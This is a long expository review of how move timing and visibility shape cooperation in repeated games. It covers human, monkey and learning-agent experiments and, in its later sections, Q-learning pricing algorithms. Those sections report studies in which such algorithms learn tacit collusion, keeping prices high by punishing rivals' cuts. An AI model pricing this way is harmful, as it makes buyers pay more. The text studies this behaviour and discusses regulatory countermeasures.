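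How often a player moves matters more than whether it moves first. If each mover is chosen at random, the player in this example must make at least 37.5% of the moves to enforce its claim in an undiscounted game. McAvoy and Hauert point out that subordinate chimpanzees groom dominant ones more often than the reverse, so subordinates have more of these strategies available. By the same reasoning, an environment that gives one agent more turns may give it more control over the other's payoff.

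*Strategic enforcement of linear payoff relations* (Taha, Mersal and Brikaa, 2026) extends the theory to three players who move in a fixed order. In its example, each player gets 4 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. One player can fix the other two's combined payoff anywhere between 2 and 8, and one of the paper's strategies holds it at 5.75. That player can also demand a surplus 1.3 times the others' combined surplus.

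Taha and colleagues state that only the first mover can use such strategies in the two-player game, but McAvoy and Hauert prove that second movers can use them. In an endless game without discounting, who counts as the first mover depends only on where an observer starts counting rounds.

Extortion does not spread well through a population. If two players each demand three times the other's surplus, neither can have any surplus, so both get only the payoff for mutual defection. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution, although they can be effective if players recognise their opponents and adjust to them. Generous zero-determinant strategies do much better. They let the opponent earn at least as much as the player using them, and two players who use them cooperate fully.

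### Evolution is not learning

In the simulations by Park and colleagues and by Zagorsky and colleagues, strategies stay fixed during a game, and those calculated to do well in the long run spread. A learning agent usually adapts to one particular partner instead.

In Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues' *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022), two players in a simultaneous donation game repeatedly considered random new strategies and tended to adopt those that earned more against their current partner. When cooperation cost a fifth of its benefit, a player that could respond only to its partner's last move had an average payoff of 0.402, while its memory-one partner averaged 0.377. Two memory-one players averaged 0.478 each. Schmid and colleagues explain that a player with fewer strategies to explore discovers more quickly how to defect. A strategy's success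 in a population therefore doesn't show that two individuals would learn it by playing each other. Even the players in this model differ from Q-learners, because they knew exactly what a new strategy would earn.

The theory still suggests that Q-learners will have difficulty cooperating when they alternate. Their random exploration affects their partners much as mistakes do. Their choices are otherwise deterministic, which is enough for Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the simultaneous game. But the cooperative equilibria of the alternating game require forgiving mutual defection with a particular probability, and ordinary Q-learning has no way to settle on one. Policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities directly, but forgiving and retaliating are equally good at equilibrium, so an agent's own reward gives it no incentive to keep the probability at the level its partner needs.

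## What happens when agents can see and answer moves as they are made?

So far, a player has either always seen the other's current move before choosing or never seen it. When agents act in real time, they may see it in some rounds and miss it in others. Two monkeys may both reach for the same grapes before either notices the other, or one may move late enough to see the other reaching and take a carrot instead. How quickly an agent can respond to a completed move also matters, because a slow response gives a defector time to profit.

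### Seeing the other's choice some of the time

In each round of what Unakafov and colleagues call a transparent game, player A sees player B's choice before making its own, B sees A's, or neither sees the other's. In their main analysis both players are equally fast on average, so each sees the other's choice with the same probability *p*. That probability ranges from 0 in simultaneous play to one half when a coin toss decides who moves first.

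In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, when two friends attend the same concert, the one whose favourite it is gets 4 and the other gets 3. If both insist on their favourites, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get 1 each. A player who sees that the other has insisted should give way, because 3 is better than 2, and a player who sees that the other has given way should insist, because 4 is better than 1. The decision is harder for a player who hasn't seen the other's choice.

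Suppose A always insists when it cannot see B's choice, and B is deciding whether to do the same. If neither sees the other's choice, which has probability 1 − 2*p*, B gets 2 by insisting and 3 by giving way. If A sees B's choice, which has probability *p*, A gives way to an insistent B, so B gets 4 by insisting and 3 by giving way. The loss and the gain are both 1, so insisting is better for B if *p* is greater than 1 − 2*p*, that is, if *p* is greater than one third.

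Below one third, the game has the same three kinds of equilibrium as the simultaneous version: A insists and B gives way, B insists and A gives way, or both choose at random when they see nothing. Above one third, insisting is the best choice for a player who sees nothing, whatever the other does, so only one equilibrium remains, in which each player insists unless it sees that the other already has. Whoever acts first gets their favourite, and the friends need no convention to decide who gives way.

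The players still clash when neither sees the other's move. At *p* = 0.4, neither sees the other's move in a fifth of rounds, and each player averages 3.2. At *p* = 0.5, this never happens, and each averages 3.5, the highest equal average the two can reach.

Visibility does nothing comparable for a single prisoner's dilemma, where every equilibrium still leads to mutual defection.

### Opposite effects in two repeated games

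Unakafov and colleagues then simulated repeated versions of both games, in 80 runs of a billion generations. Strategies could depend on the previous round and on what a player saw in the current one. A memory-one strategy therefore needed twelve probabilities instead of four, with four each for seeing one action, seeing the other and seeing nothing. Strategies that earned more than average spread, new ones appeared at random, and every player had some chance of making an unintended move.

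| Strategy | *p* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 62.9 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Dilemma: Leader-Follower | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 17.8 |
| Concerts: Challenger, two variants | 62.5 | 57.1 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Concerts: Turn-taker | 37.5 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Concerts: Leader-Follower | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 26.1 | 74.6 | 100.0 |

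*Percentage of the population using each strategy. Other strategies, many of them short-lived, make up the rest.*

In the concert game, high visibility made coordination more common and much quicker to develop. When players saw nothing, the most successful strategy was Challenger. Two Challengers both insist, getting 2 points each, until one gives way by mistake. That player then keeps giving way until another mistake starts a new contest. Turn-takers alternate between the two concerts, which is fair but requires both players to keep track of whose turn it is. Leader-Followers use the equilibrium strategy from the single round, insisting unless they see the other player insist first. If they can't see each other, they all act as leaders and clash endlessly. At *p* = 0.5, Leader-Follower took over completely.

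In the dilemma, cooperation developed quickly at low visibility, took longer at moderate visibility and became much rarer from *p* = 0.4. Win-Stay Lose-Shift supported cooperation at lower visibility but declined as the game came to resemble one with sequential moves. A treacherous variant also threatens it by doing better whenever *p* is above 0. This variant cooperates when it cannot see its partner's choice and defects when it can. It cannot persist against other strategies, and Leader-Follower quickly replaces it.

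In the dilemma, a Leader-Follower player defects if it acts first and cooperates if it sees that its partner has defected. The leader gets 5 and the follower 0, so two equally fast players average 2.5 each, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. This is a form of turn-taking in which the order is random. Over six rounds, about 11% of the players would follow so often that they would have earned more by always defecting. Even so, the strategy was the most common at *p* = 0.5, because most others appeared and disappeared quickly. The population's average payoff was only about 2.

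The harm from visibility depends on the payoff for mutual cooperation. When Unakafov and colleagues raised that payoff from 3 to more than 3.2, cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility, although high visibility still slightly reduced their share.

People in Valencia, by contrast, cooperated more when the second mover saw the first move, because this reduced their risk. In an evolving population, seeing a partner's move also lets a player exploit a partner who has already committed to cooperating. Strategies that do this can undermine cooperation even if they don't last.

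In the concert game, a player gains by acting before its partner, so evolution would favour the shortest possible reaction time, whereas in the dilemma a player usually gains by waiting. Unakafov and colleagues therefore expect players to end up equally fast in the first game and equally slow in the second, so they gave all players the same average speed. If one player were always faster in the concert game, Leader-Follower would give that player its favourite every time.

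### How quickly a player can retaliate

A player who can't see its partner's current choice can still respond afterwards. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested how much the delay before a response matters. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, switching between cooperation and defection whenever they liked. Both saw every switch almost immediately, and their earnings accumulated at a rate set by their current choices. Other groups played eight rounds of simultaneous moves over the same minute, or made one choice for the whole minute. Everyone got a new partner after each minute.

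Mutual cooperation paid 10 for a full minute, and cooperating with a defector paid 0. The other two payoffs varied.

| Temptation | Mutual defection | Continuous play | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

*Median share of the minute in which both players cooperated, once participants had experience.*

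Defection does so badly in continuous play because partners can respond quickly. For the second row, suppose that both players are cooperating halfway through the minute. A player who defects earns at a rate of 18 instead of 10 until the partner responds. If both then keep defecting, each earns at a rate of 4 for the rest of the minute. The median response took 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the minute, so the defector gains 0.08 points and then loses 2.94. With eight rounds, the partner can't respond for an eighth of the minute, so the defector gains 1 point and then loses 2.25.

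Defecting against someone who would cooperate to the end is therefore profitable only in about the last 1.4 seconds of continuous play, compared with the last two of eight rounds, a quarter of the game. Players behaved much as this suggests. Nearly half never broke off mutual cooperation, and those who did typically ended it with less than three seconds left. Players who defected earlier usually went back to cooperating, and the pair recovered in 85% of cases.

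Fast reactions also reduce how much a player risks by offering to cooperate. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation loses a little until the partner follows, and can switch back if the partner doesn't. The computer chose the players' starting actions at random, so three quarters of pairs began without mutual cooperation. Of those, 95% reached it at some point in the minute, and the median pair took 2.89 seconds.

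Standard theory predicts none of this cooperation, because everyone knows when the game ends. Each player wants to defect just before the other does, so by backward induction both defect from the start. Friedman and Oprea, building on a 1986 analysis by Roy Radner, argue that this reasoning matters little when reactions are fast. With the payoffs used above, a player who cooperates until its partner defects earns less than it would by timing its own defection perfectly, but the difference is at most 12 points times the reaction lag as a fraction of the minute. If the lag is 1% of the minute, that is 0.12 points. Defecting far too early can lose a player several points. A player who doesn't mind losing about a tenth of a point therefore has little reason to race the other to defect.

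From this argument, they derived a prediction for the median share of time in cooperation:

1 − √2 × *xτ*/(10 − *y*)

Here *x* is the temptation payoff, *y* is the payoff for mutual defection and *τ* is the reaction lag as a share of the minute. With *x* = 18 and *y* = 4, the formula predicts 93% cooperation if the minute has 60 rounds, 86% with 30, 72% with 15, 47% with 8, and none with 4 or 2. Friedman and Oprea then ran new sessions with each number of rounds. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 rounds, was near the predictions with 8, 15 and 30, and came close to the continuous level with 60.

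The formula's success is good evidence that the lag matters, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Friedman and Oprea considered only strategies that cooperate conditionally until some chosen time, and they assumed a particular spread of stopping times. They acknowledge that the game has many other near-equilibria.

The version with 60 rounds shows that players do not need to see each other's current choices to cooperate. They moved simultaneously in every round, yet they cooperated almost as much as in continuous play. The short rounds helped because a defector could profit for only one second out of 60 before its partner answered.

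For learning agents, shorter time steps have this effect only if the discount factor rises too, because the patience threshold applies to each step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per step weighs one step's gain from defecting against the same discounted future whether a step lasts a second or half a second. With half-second steps, it needs a discount factor of about 0.95 to value a reward one second away as much as it did with one-second steps. A designer who shortens the steps but leaves the discount factor alone makes the agents less patient in real time, which cancels the benefit of their faster reactions.

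### When faster play makes cooperation harder

The participants in this experiment saw their partner's choices without error. If players see only noisy evidence of what others have done, faster play can have the opposite effect. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) compared three changes that are equivalent when players observe each other perfectly. These were lowering the interest rate, so that future payoffs count for more, shortening the time players must hold their actions fixed, and shortening the delay before they receive information. With imperfect observation, lowering the interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes always make less possible when the interest rate is already low.

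One reason is that a short period gives players less evidence for deciding whether to punish. Suppose a player receives one report after each of its partner's moves, and the report is bad 40% of the time if the partner cooperated and 60% of the time if it defected. If the player punishes every bad report, it will punish 40% of its partner's cooperative moves. If it waits for 100 reports and punishes only when at least half are bad, it will wrongly punish a partner that always cooperates about 3% of the time and correctly punish one that always defects about 98% of the time.

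Waiting also hides information that a partner could exploit. A player who learns halfway through that its reports have been unusually good might decide it can safely defect for a while. If the reports arrive together at the end, it can't adjust its behaviour in response to them.

Noise about a partner's past moves can make quick responses harmful, much as noise about a leader's move can remove the advantage of moving first. Learning agents may face a similar difficulty even when they see every action correctly, because a defection could be part of a partner's policy or random exploration. An agent that responds immediately can't tell which it was, but waiting for a pattern gives a real defector more time to profit.

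### Two coffee shops

In a coordination game, a player can use fast reactions to get out of the other player's way, rather than to punish as in the dilemma. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) studied this in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* with a game they call Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time and want to avoid each other. One of the two coffee shops is better, but if they both go to the same shop, neither enjoys the break.

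Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people online and paired each with the same partner for 50 or 60 rounds. Each player steered a figure on a screen towards one of two targets, with the better target placed at random at the top or bottom. The worse target paid 1 cent, and the better one paid 2 cents in the low-stakes version and 4 cents in the high-stakes version. If both players were at the same target when one of them reached it, neither got anything.

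In half of the experiment, players committed to a target before seeing the other's choice, and their figures then travelled there. In the other half, they could change direction at any time. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues later gave the same task to simulated learning agents in *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2020).

| Measure | Committed, low stakes | Continuous, low stakes | Committed, high stakes | Continuous, high stakes |
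|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, people | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Efficiency, agents | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Fairness, people | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Fairness, agents | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unpredictability, people | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, agents | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

*Efficiency is the share of the available reward that a pair earned. Fairness is 1 if both players got the better target equally often and 0 if one always got it. Unpredictability measures how surprising each round was, given the one before, so a low value means a stable pattern.*

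Continuous movement made people more efficient whether the stakes were low or high, because they could see a collision coming and avoid it. It also made them fairer, although the difference was statistically significant only at high stakes.

The effect of continuous movement on stability depended on the stakes. Pairs that could move continuously had less stable patterns than pairs that committed in advance when the better target was worth only twice as much as the worse one, but more stable patterns when it was worth four times as much. Hawkins and Goldstone explain this by how long both players headed for the better target before one gave way. With high stakes, players held out longer in the early rounds, but these conflicts soon became shorter than in the low-stakes version. The players seem to have adopted a convention to avoid repeated conflict. With low stakes, they continued to work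 out who would give way during each round, much as pedestrians in a crowd avoid each other without a rule about which side to pass on.

Seeing a partner's moves can therefore substitute for a convention. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, looked for this effect in a game without conflict. Two people each chose between the same two colours, drawn from a set of seven, and scored if they matched. They could match reliably by developing a shared ranking of the colours. If they could see each other's screens, one could also copy the other.

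In Mohan and Biro's experiment, 12 of the 20 pairs whose members couldn't see each other's screens in the first session developed a shared ranking, compared with 7 of the 20 pairs whose members could. The difference was not statistically significant, but the rankings that did develop were more stable when the screens were hidden. Pairs that had developed a ranking tended to keep it when they were later allowed to see each other's screens, even though copying might have been easier.

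### Learning agents with reflexes

The agents that Freire and colleagues built have two layers. The lower layer has fixed reflexes that steer an agent towards the targets and away from the other agent. The upper layer learns by trial and error. It stores only whether the agent got the better target, got the worse one or tied in the last round, and it chooses whether to go for the better target, go for the worse one or leave the decision to the reflexes. If it chooses a target, it switches off the attraction to the other one, but the agent still avoids collisions.

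The upper layer is an actor-critic learner. Its critic estimates how much reward will follow each outcome, and its actor makes an option more likely when the result is better than the critic's estimate. Freire and colleagues ran 50 pairs of agents in each version of the game, for as many rounds as the human pairs played.

With continuous movement, the agents matched people's efficiency. Like people, they were more stable when the stakes were high, although they were much less predictable than people throughout. When the agents had to commit in advance, their efficiency was about 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 that two agents would get by tossing coins. People reached about 0.7 in that version, perhaps because a person can grasp the idea of taking turns and apply it at once. The agent has to learn separately what to do after each outcome, and has only 50 or 60 rounds to do it.

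These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because the agents in the committed version used only the upper layer and so lost their reflexes as well as their view of the other agent. The designers had also built in the reflex that prevents collisions. The journal version of *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* adds that the learning parameters came from a search for settings that fit the human data, so the agents' resemblance to people is partly by design.

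Freire and colleagues tested what each layer contributes to continuous play. Agents with only the reflexes or only the learner tied more often and had less stable patterns. The reflexes alone can't decide who should get the better target, and the learner alone can't correct a clash once it has begun. As the ratio between the two rewards rose in steps from 1 to 32, agents left the decision to their reflexes less often.

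### Taking turns or giving way

Some pairs of agents learned to take turns, while in others one agent always got the better target. Both conventions appeared most often, and lasted longest, in the version with continuous movement and high stakes. The agents have enough memory to follow either convention. An agent that takes turns goes for the opposite kind of target from the one it got last time, while in a pair with a dominant agent, each agent goes for the same kind again. Once a pair has settled into either pattern, an agent that departs from it alone risks a tie, which gives no reward. A dominated agent may therefore keep accepting a reward of 1 while its partner gets 4.

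Both conventions in this game give the pair all the available reward, so total reward can't explain which one develops. In other games, taking turns yields much more reward than any fixed pattern both players would accept. *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) studies such a case, in which drivers choose between a freeway and a side road every day.

| A's route / B's route | Freeway | Side road |
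|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| Side road | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

*A's payoff stands before B's in each cell.*

The freeway is better for each driver whatever the other does, so in a single round both take it and get 0. If they take turns on the side road, they average 100 each. Alternating beats repeating a symmetric outcome if the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice the equal one. Here the unequal payoffs add up to 200, and twice the equal payoff is 0. In the first section's dilemma, alternating does worse than mutual cooperation, because the temptation and sucker payoffs add up to 62 and two cooperators earn 80 together.

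Helbing and colleagues expected people to take turns in games that pass the test and to make matching choices in games that don't. In their experiments, both players in a pair tended to choose the freeway at first, but after many rounds they often began to alternate. In one representative pair, steady alternation started only after about 220 of 300 rounds. For alternation to start, one player has to accept a loss by taking the side road, and the other then has to do the same in a later round.

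A reinforcement learning model reproduced the study's main findings for groups of two and four. Its simulated drivers learn from past experience and trial and error. They follow a version of win-stay, lose-shift, and higher average payoffs seem to lead them to adopt more complex patterns. Learning agents can thus discover turn-taking without a fairness rule, as long as alternating is rewarded and they explore enough to find it.

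Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023) found in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* that whether pairs take turns also depends on how well they understand the game. Two people or two monkeys sat on either side of a transparent touchscreen, and each chose a red or blue target while watching the other's hand. The two had learned to prefer different colours, and both earned a bonus for choosing the same one, so the game was a version of Bach or Stravinsky. The players received no explicit instructions.

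Of 19 human pairs, 10 took turns, either switching colours every round or staying with each for a block of rounds. Five always chose the same person's favourite, two kept insisting on different colours, and the last two followed none of these patterns. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 people in turn-taking pairs could explain the payoffs, but only 1 of the other 18 could. Understanding the game may lead people to share, but people who had already begun to alternate also had a better chance to see how the payoffs worked.

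None of nine macaque pairs took turns in this way. Five settled on one monkey's favourite colour. The other four always chose the same side of the screen, and because the colours changed sides at random, each monkey got its favourite about half the time. Some human pairs in Battle of the Exes had found a similar solution, in which each player always went to the same location. This kind of solution spreads the better payoff fairly without anyone having to remember whose turn it is. Among the human pairs, it was more common when players had to commit in advance.

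The monkeys earned about as much in total as the people did, even with simpler conventions. Two macaques did learn to switch between colours after training with a human partner. People were equally likely to start a switch towards their own favourite colour or away from it, but these monkeys chose the colour preferred by whichever of them moved faster. Moeller and colleagues could account for this behaviour with a model of how likely each monkey was to see the other's action before moving. The monkeys appeared to take turns because each competed to go first and neither won every time.

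## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude more when they take turns?

Pricing is a good test of how timing affects learning agents because researchers have run the same basic method, Q-learning, with prices that change simultaneously, in turn and at random moments. Two sellers also face a social dilemma. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they cooperate by keeping prices high, which makes buyers pay more.

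High prices alone do not prove collusion. Economists usually reserve the word for firms that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. In the price game described earlier, prices rose when one firm moved first, although the firms met only once and could not punish each other. Studies of pricing algorithms therefore look at how the algorithms respond to price cuts as well as at their profits, which they measure with a collusion index:

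(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the firms earn what they would in the equilibrium of a single round, and 1 if they earn the maximum joint profit.

### Simultaneous prices with one period of memory

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of Q-learners set prices simultaneously in a simulated market. The two products differ slightly, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and each algorithm picks from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. An algorithm's state is both firms' prices in the previous period, which gives 225 states and 3,375 values to estimate. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. A session normally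 ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90. The set of available prices doesn't seem to explain this by itself, because algorithms with no memory of the last period learned to price almost competitively, and so did algorithms that gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of the usual 0.95, the index was only 0.16. By comparison, two firms that picked at random from the same 15 prices would have an index of about 0.5, according to profit figures in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), because few of those prices are below the competitive level.

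To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms finish learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the discounted profits of the firm that made it, typically by 3% to 4%.

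No pair learned grim trigger. Random exploration would eventually have set it off and ended cooperation, so only strategies that recover from a price cut could last. The algorithms also colluded in larger groups, though less strongly, with an index of 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

### Alternating prices without memory

Two competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) therefore has Q-learners take turns setting prices in a market model that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed in 1988. Each firm's price stays in force for two periods, until its next turn. The products are identical, so the cheaper firm serves every customer, and firms with equal prices split the market. Customers buy 1 − *p* units at price *p*, and the firms have no costs. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125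 per period.

An algorithm's state is just the rival's current price. Ordinary Q-learning would update an estimate after one period, but here the firm's price also affects its profit in the period when the rival moves. Klein's version waits for both profits:

Q(s, p) ← Q(s, p) + α [ π(p, s) + γ π(p, s′) + γ² max Q(s′, p′) − Q(s, p) ]

Here *s* is the rival's price when the firm chooses *p*, *s′* is the rival's next price, and π is the firm's profit at each pair of prices. The last term is multiplied by γ² because the firm's next choice is two periods away.

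In the main experiment, the algorithms could set any price that was a multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1. Suppose both charge 1/2 and it is A's turn. If A stays at 1/2, and B does too, A earns 0.125 in this period and again in the next. If A cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 0.222 from the whole market, but B can then cut to 1/6 and leave A with nothing in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying earns A 0.244 over the two periods, while cutting earns it 0.222 and leaves it facing a rival that charges only 1/6.

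When firms take turns setting prices, a firm's price cut is still in force when its rival moves, so the rival can punish the cut without remembering anything. When firms set prices simultaneously, the cut has already ended by the time the rival can respond, so the rival has to remember it to punish it.

Taking turns to set prices can raise profits even if nobody colludes. Suppose the firms undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches zero, and then one of them jumps back to 2/3. Each earns 0.061 per period on average, almost half its profit at the monopoly price. Klein used this cycle, which approximates the most competitive equilibrium that Maskin and Tirole found, as the benchmark. A run counted as a collusive equilibrium if profits exceeded the benchmark and neither algorithm could gain by changing its strategy.

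Of 1,000 runs with 500,000 periods each, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, including 241 at the joint-profit maximum. The definition of collusive is lenient, because two firms that always charged 1/6 would earn only 0.069 each and still meet it. However, most runs ended with profits at or just below the monopoly level. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in the 241 most profitable runs, the cut set off a price war that cost that firm more than it had gained. After a few periods, prices jumped back to the monopoly level.

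### Who pays to raise the price again

When Klein divided the price range into 24 intervals instead of six, the algorithms rarely settled on a fixed price, and almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. In most periods the market price fell slightly, and occasionally it rose sharply. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth price cycle, and petrol prices often follow it.

One firm has to end the price war by charging more than its rival, which means selling nothing for a while. In Klein's simulations, the same firm always did this. A short cycle with the coarser set of prices shows how much this can cost.

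| Move | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raises its price | 4/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.139 |
| B undercuts | 4/6 | 3/6 | 0 | 0.250 |
| A undercuts | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.222 | 0 |
| B undercuts | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.139 |
| Average | | | 0.056 | 0.132 |

*An invented cycle in Klein's market. After the last move, A raises its price again.*

B earns slightly more than its share of the monopoly profit, while A earns less than half as much as B. Klein found a similar split with 24 intervals. One algorithm usually earned about as much as it would under full collusion, or more, and its strategy was a best response to the other's. The other algorithm earned less and could have done better with a different strategy. Customers still paid more than in the competitive benchmark.

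In Maskin and Tirole's theory, both firms randomise when the price is low. Each sometimes waits for the other to raise its price, so neither always bears the cost of raising first. Q-learners can't learn to randomise in this way, which also limits them in the alternating prisoner's dilemma.

Klein also let the algorithms respond to their own previous price. This raised average profits moderately, but the algorithms took longer to learn and reached equilibrium less often.

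### Changing only the timing

Comparing Klein's experiments with those of Calvano and colleagues can't show which timing leads to more collusion, because the two markets differ in their products, prices and competitive benchmarks. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) varies the timing within one market, based on the one Calvano and colleagues used.

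In their model, each firm changes its price at random moments. Whenever one firm does so, the other changes its price at the same moment with probability *q*. The firms always move simultaneously if *q* is 1 and never do if *q* is 0. Even when *q* is 0, they do not strictly alternate, because one firm may move several times before the other does.

Conjeaud and colleagues also varied what the algorithms could respond to.

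| What an algorithm responds to | Firms always move together (*q* = 1) | Firms never move together (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collusive profits if exploration is rare | Close to competitive profits |
| Rival's average price since the firm's own last move | Collusion with punishment | Hardly any punishment, profits barely above those from random pricing |
| Rival's current price | Collusion with punishment | Collusion with punishment |

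*In the last two settings, an algorithm also takes its own previous price into account.*

Algorithms with no state keep only one estimate for each price. They can't punish a rival, but they can still cooperate in the irregular cycles described in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. These cycles require both firms to return to high prices at about the same time. If only one firm can move at a time, it raises its price alone while its rival still charges a low one. It then earns even less than before and learns to avoid the high price.

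Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the timing mid-run. Two algorithms choosing between a high and a low price first made 100,000 simultaneous moves. They alternated between phases of cooperation and defection, and cooperated often enough to keep their estimates high. After the switch to separate moves, the estimates fell steadily and the algorithms ended up charging the low price most of the time. The published graph shows only one representative run, but collusion also largely disappeared at low *q* in the main experiment, which used 100 runs for each combination of *q* and exploration rate.

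These learners colluded when they moved simultaneously, whereas Calvano and colleagues found that algorithms without memory priced almost competitively. A likely reason is that the newer experiment's algorithms kept exploring at a constant rate, while those of Calvano and colleagues gradually stopped exploring.

When firms always move together, knowing a rival's average price since the last move is enough for collusion, because the rival has charged only one price in that time. When they move separately, the average can hide a recent cut. Suppose the rival charges 1.90 for nine tenths of the time between a firm's moves and then drops to 1.50. The average is 1.86, the same as if the rival had cut its price slightly, to 1.86, at the start. The firm can't tell whether the rival made a large cut that it should punish or a small one that it should ignore. Pearce and colleagues found a similar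 difficulty with noisy observation in repeated partnerships.

Profits in this setting were still well above the competitive level, despite the low index. Random pricing from a very similar range gives an index of about 0.5, and the algorithms' profits were barely above that level. The absence of punishment is stronger evidence that collusion broke down. Conjeaud and colleagues forced price cuts on trained algorithms and on algorithms that had barely begun to learn, and recorded how prices moved afterwards. At high *q*, a clustering program could separate the two groups by the shape of their responses. At low *q*, it could hardly separate them when the algorithms were given only the average price, but it still could when they were given the current price.

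Each result for algorithms with a state comes from only ten runs per value of *q*, compared with 1,000 runs per setting in the experiments by Klein and by Calvano and colleagues. Ten runs are enough to show a large difference between giving the algorithms the average price and giving them the current one, but not to measure small differences between neighbouring values of *q*.

Klein's algorithms also see the rival's current price, so their collusion is consistent with these results. But neither Klein's results nor these show that taking turns makes algorithms collude more. In the market that Conjeaud and colleagues studied, moving separately never increased collusion overall. It reduced collusion little when each firm could see the other's current price, and more when they couldn't. Nobody has yet tested strict alternation in the same market.

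### Should firms have to change their prices together?

Klein suggests that regulators could prevent collusion in his setting by making firms change prices at the same time and stopping their algorithms from using past prices. Both conditions matter, since the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues moved simultaneously and colluded by remembering the last period. But the results for learners without a state suggest that even both may not be enough, because those learners could collude only when they moved simultaneously.

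Since 2001, a Western Australian scheme called FuelWatch has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time, once a day. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies associate the scheme with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices but lets stations change them at different times, and greater transparency seems to have increased competition there.

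The comparison fits the simulations, but the two countries' petrol markets may differ in many other ways. FuelWatch also began long before learning algorithms were common. Conjeaud and colleagues recommend random delays between price changes. They also suggest that online marketplaces give sellers' algorithms average prices over time instead of rivals' current prices.

### When one firm changes its prices more often

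Firms may also differ in how often they can change prices. A firm that updates weekly is committed to its price for the week, while a rival that updates hourly can see that price and respond many times. The slower firm therefore acts as a Stackelberg leader. In the earlier price game, both firms earned more when one of them led, and the follower gained more than the leader.

Brown and MacKay modelled this in a paper that Klein reviews. Their firms set prices with automated rules that respond to the rival's price, and they already know how the market works, so they do not learn. If the firms can choose how often to update their prices, they choose different frequencies, because both profit when one leads and the other follows. Brown and MacKay also present data from online retailers that fit the model. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration (2025)* reports further results in which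 unequal pricing technology increases collusion.

In Brown and MacKay's analysis, firms raise prices without punishing anyone, so Klein treats the effect as a change in the game rather than as learned collusion. Brown and MacKay also consider the case in which both firms can respond immediately. A firm can then induce its rival to charge more by making its own price depend on the rival's, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026).

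Commitment may explain part of Klein's result too. Calvano and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume a price stays fixed while the rival moves, because software can change prices very quickly. They add that this commitment may itself help firms coordinate, as Maskin and Tirole argued in theory and Leufkens and Peeters found in a 2011 laboratory experiment. Klein's algorithms did not outperform the people in that experiment.

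### Another meaning of "asynchronous"

Conjeaud and colleagues call firms asynchronous if they change prices at different times. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes use the word for how a single algorithm learns. They call ordinary Q-learning asynchronous because an algorithm that charges 1.90 updates only its estimate for that price and leaves its estimates for the other 14 prices unchanged. A synchronous learner also calculates what it would have earned at each of the other prices, given the rival's price, and updates all 15 estimates.

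In one set of simulations, asynchronous learning led to high prices and synchronous learning to competitive ones. Synchronous learning therefore prevents collusion, even though synchronous moves help learners without a state to collude. An experimenter can vary the two separately, because firms that always move at the same time can use either kind of learning.

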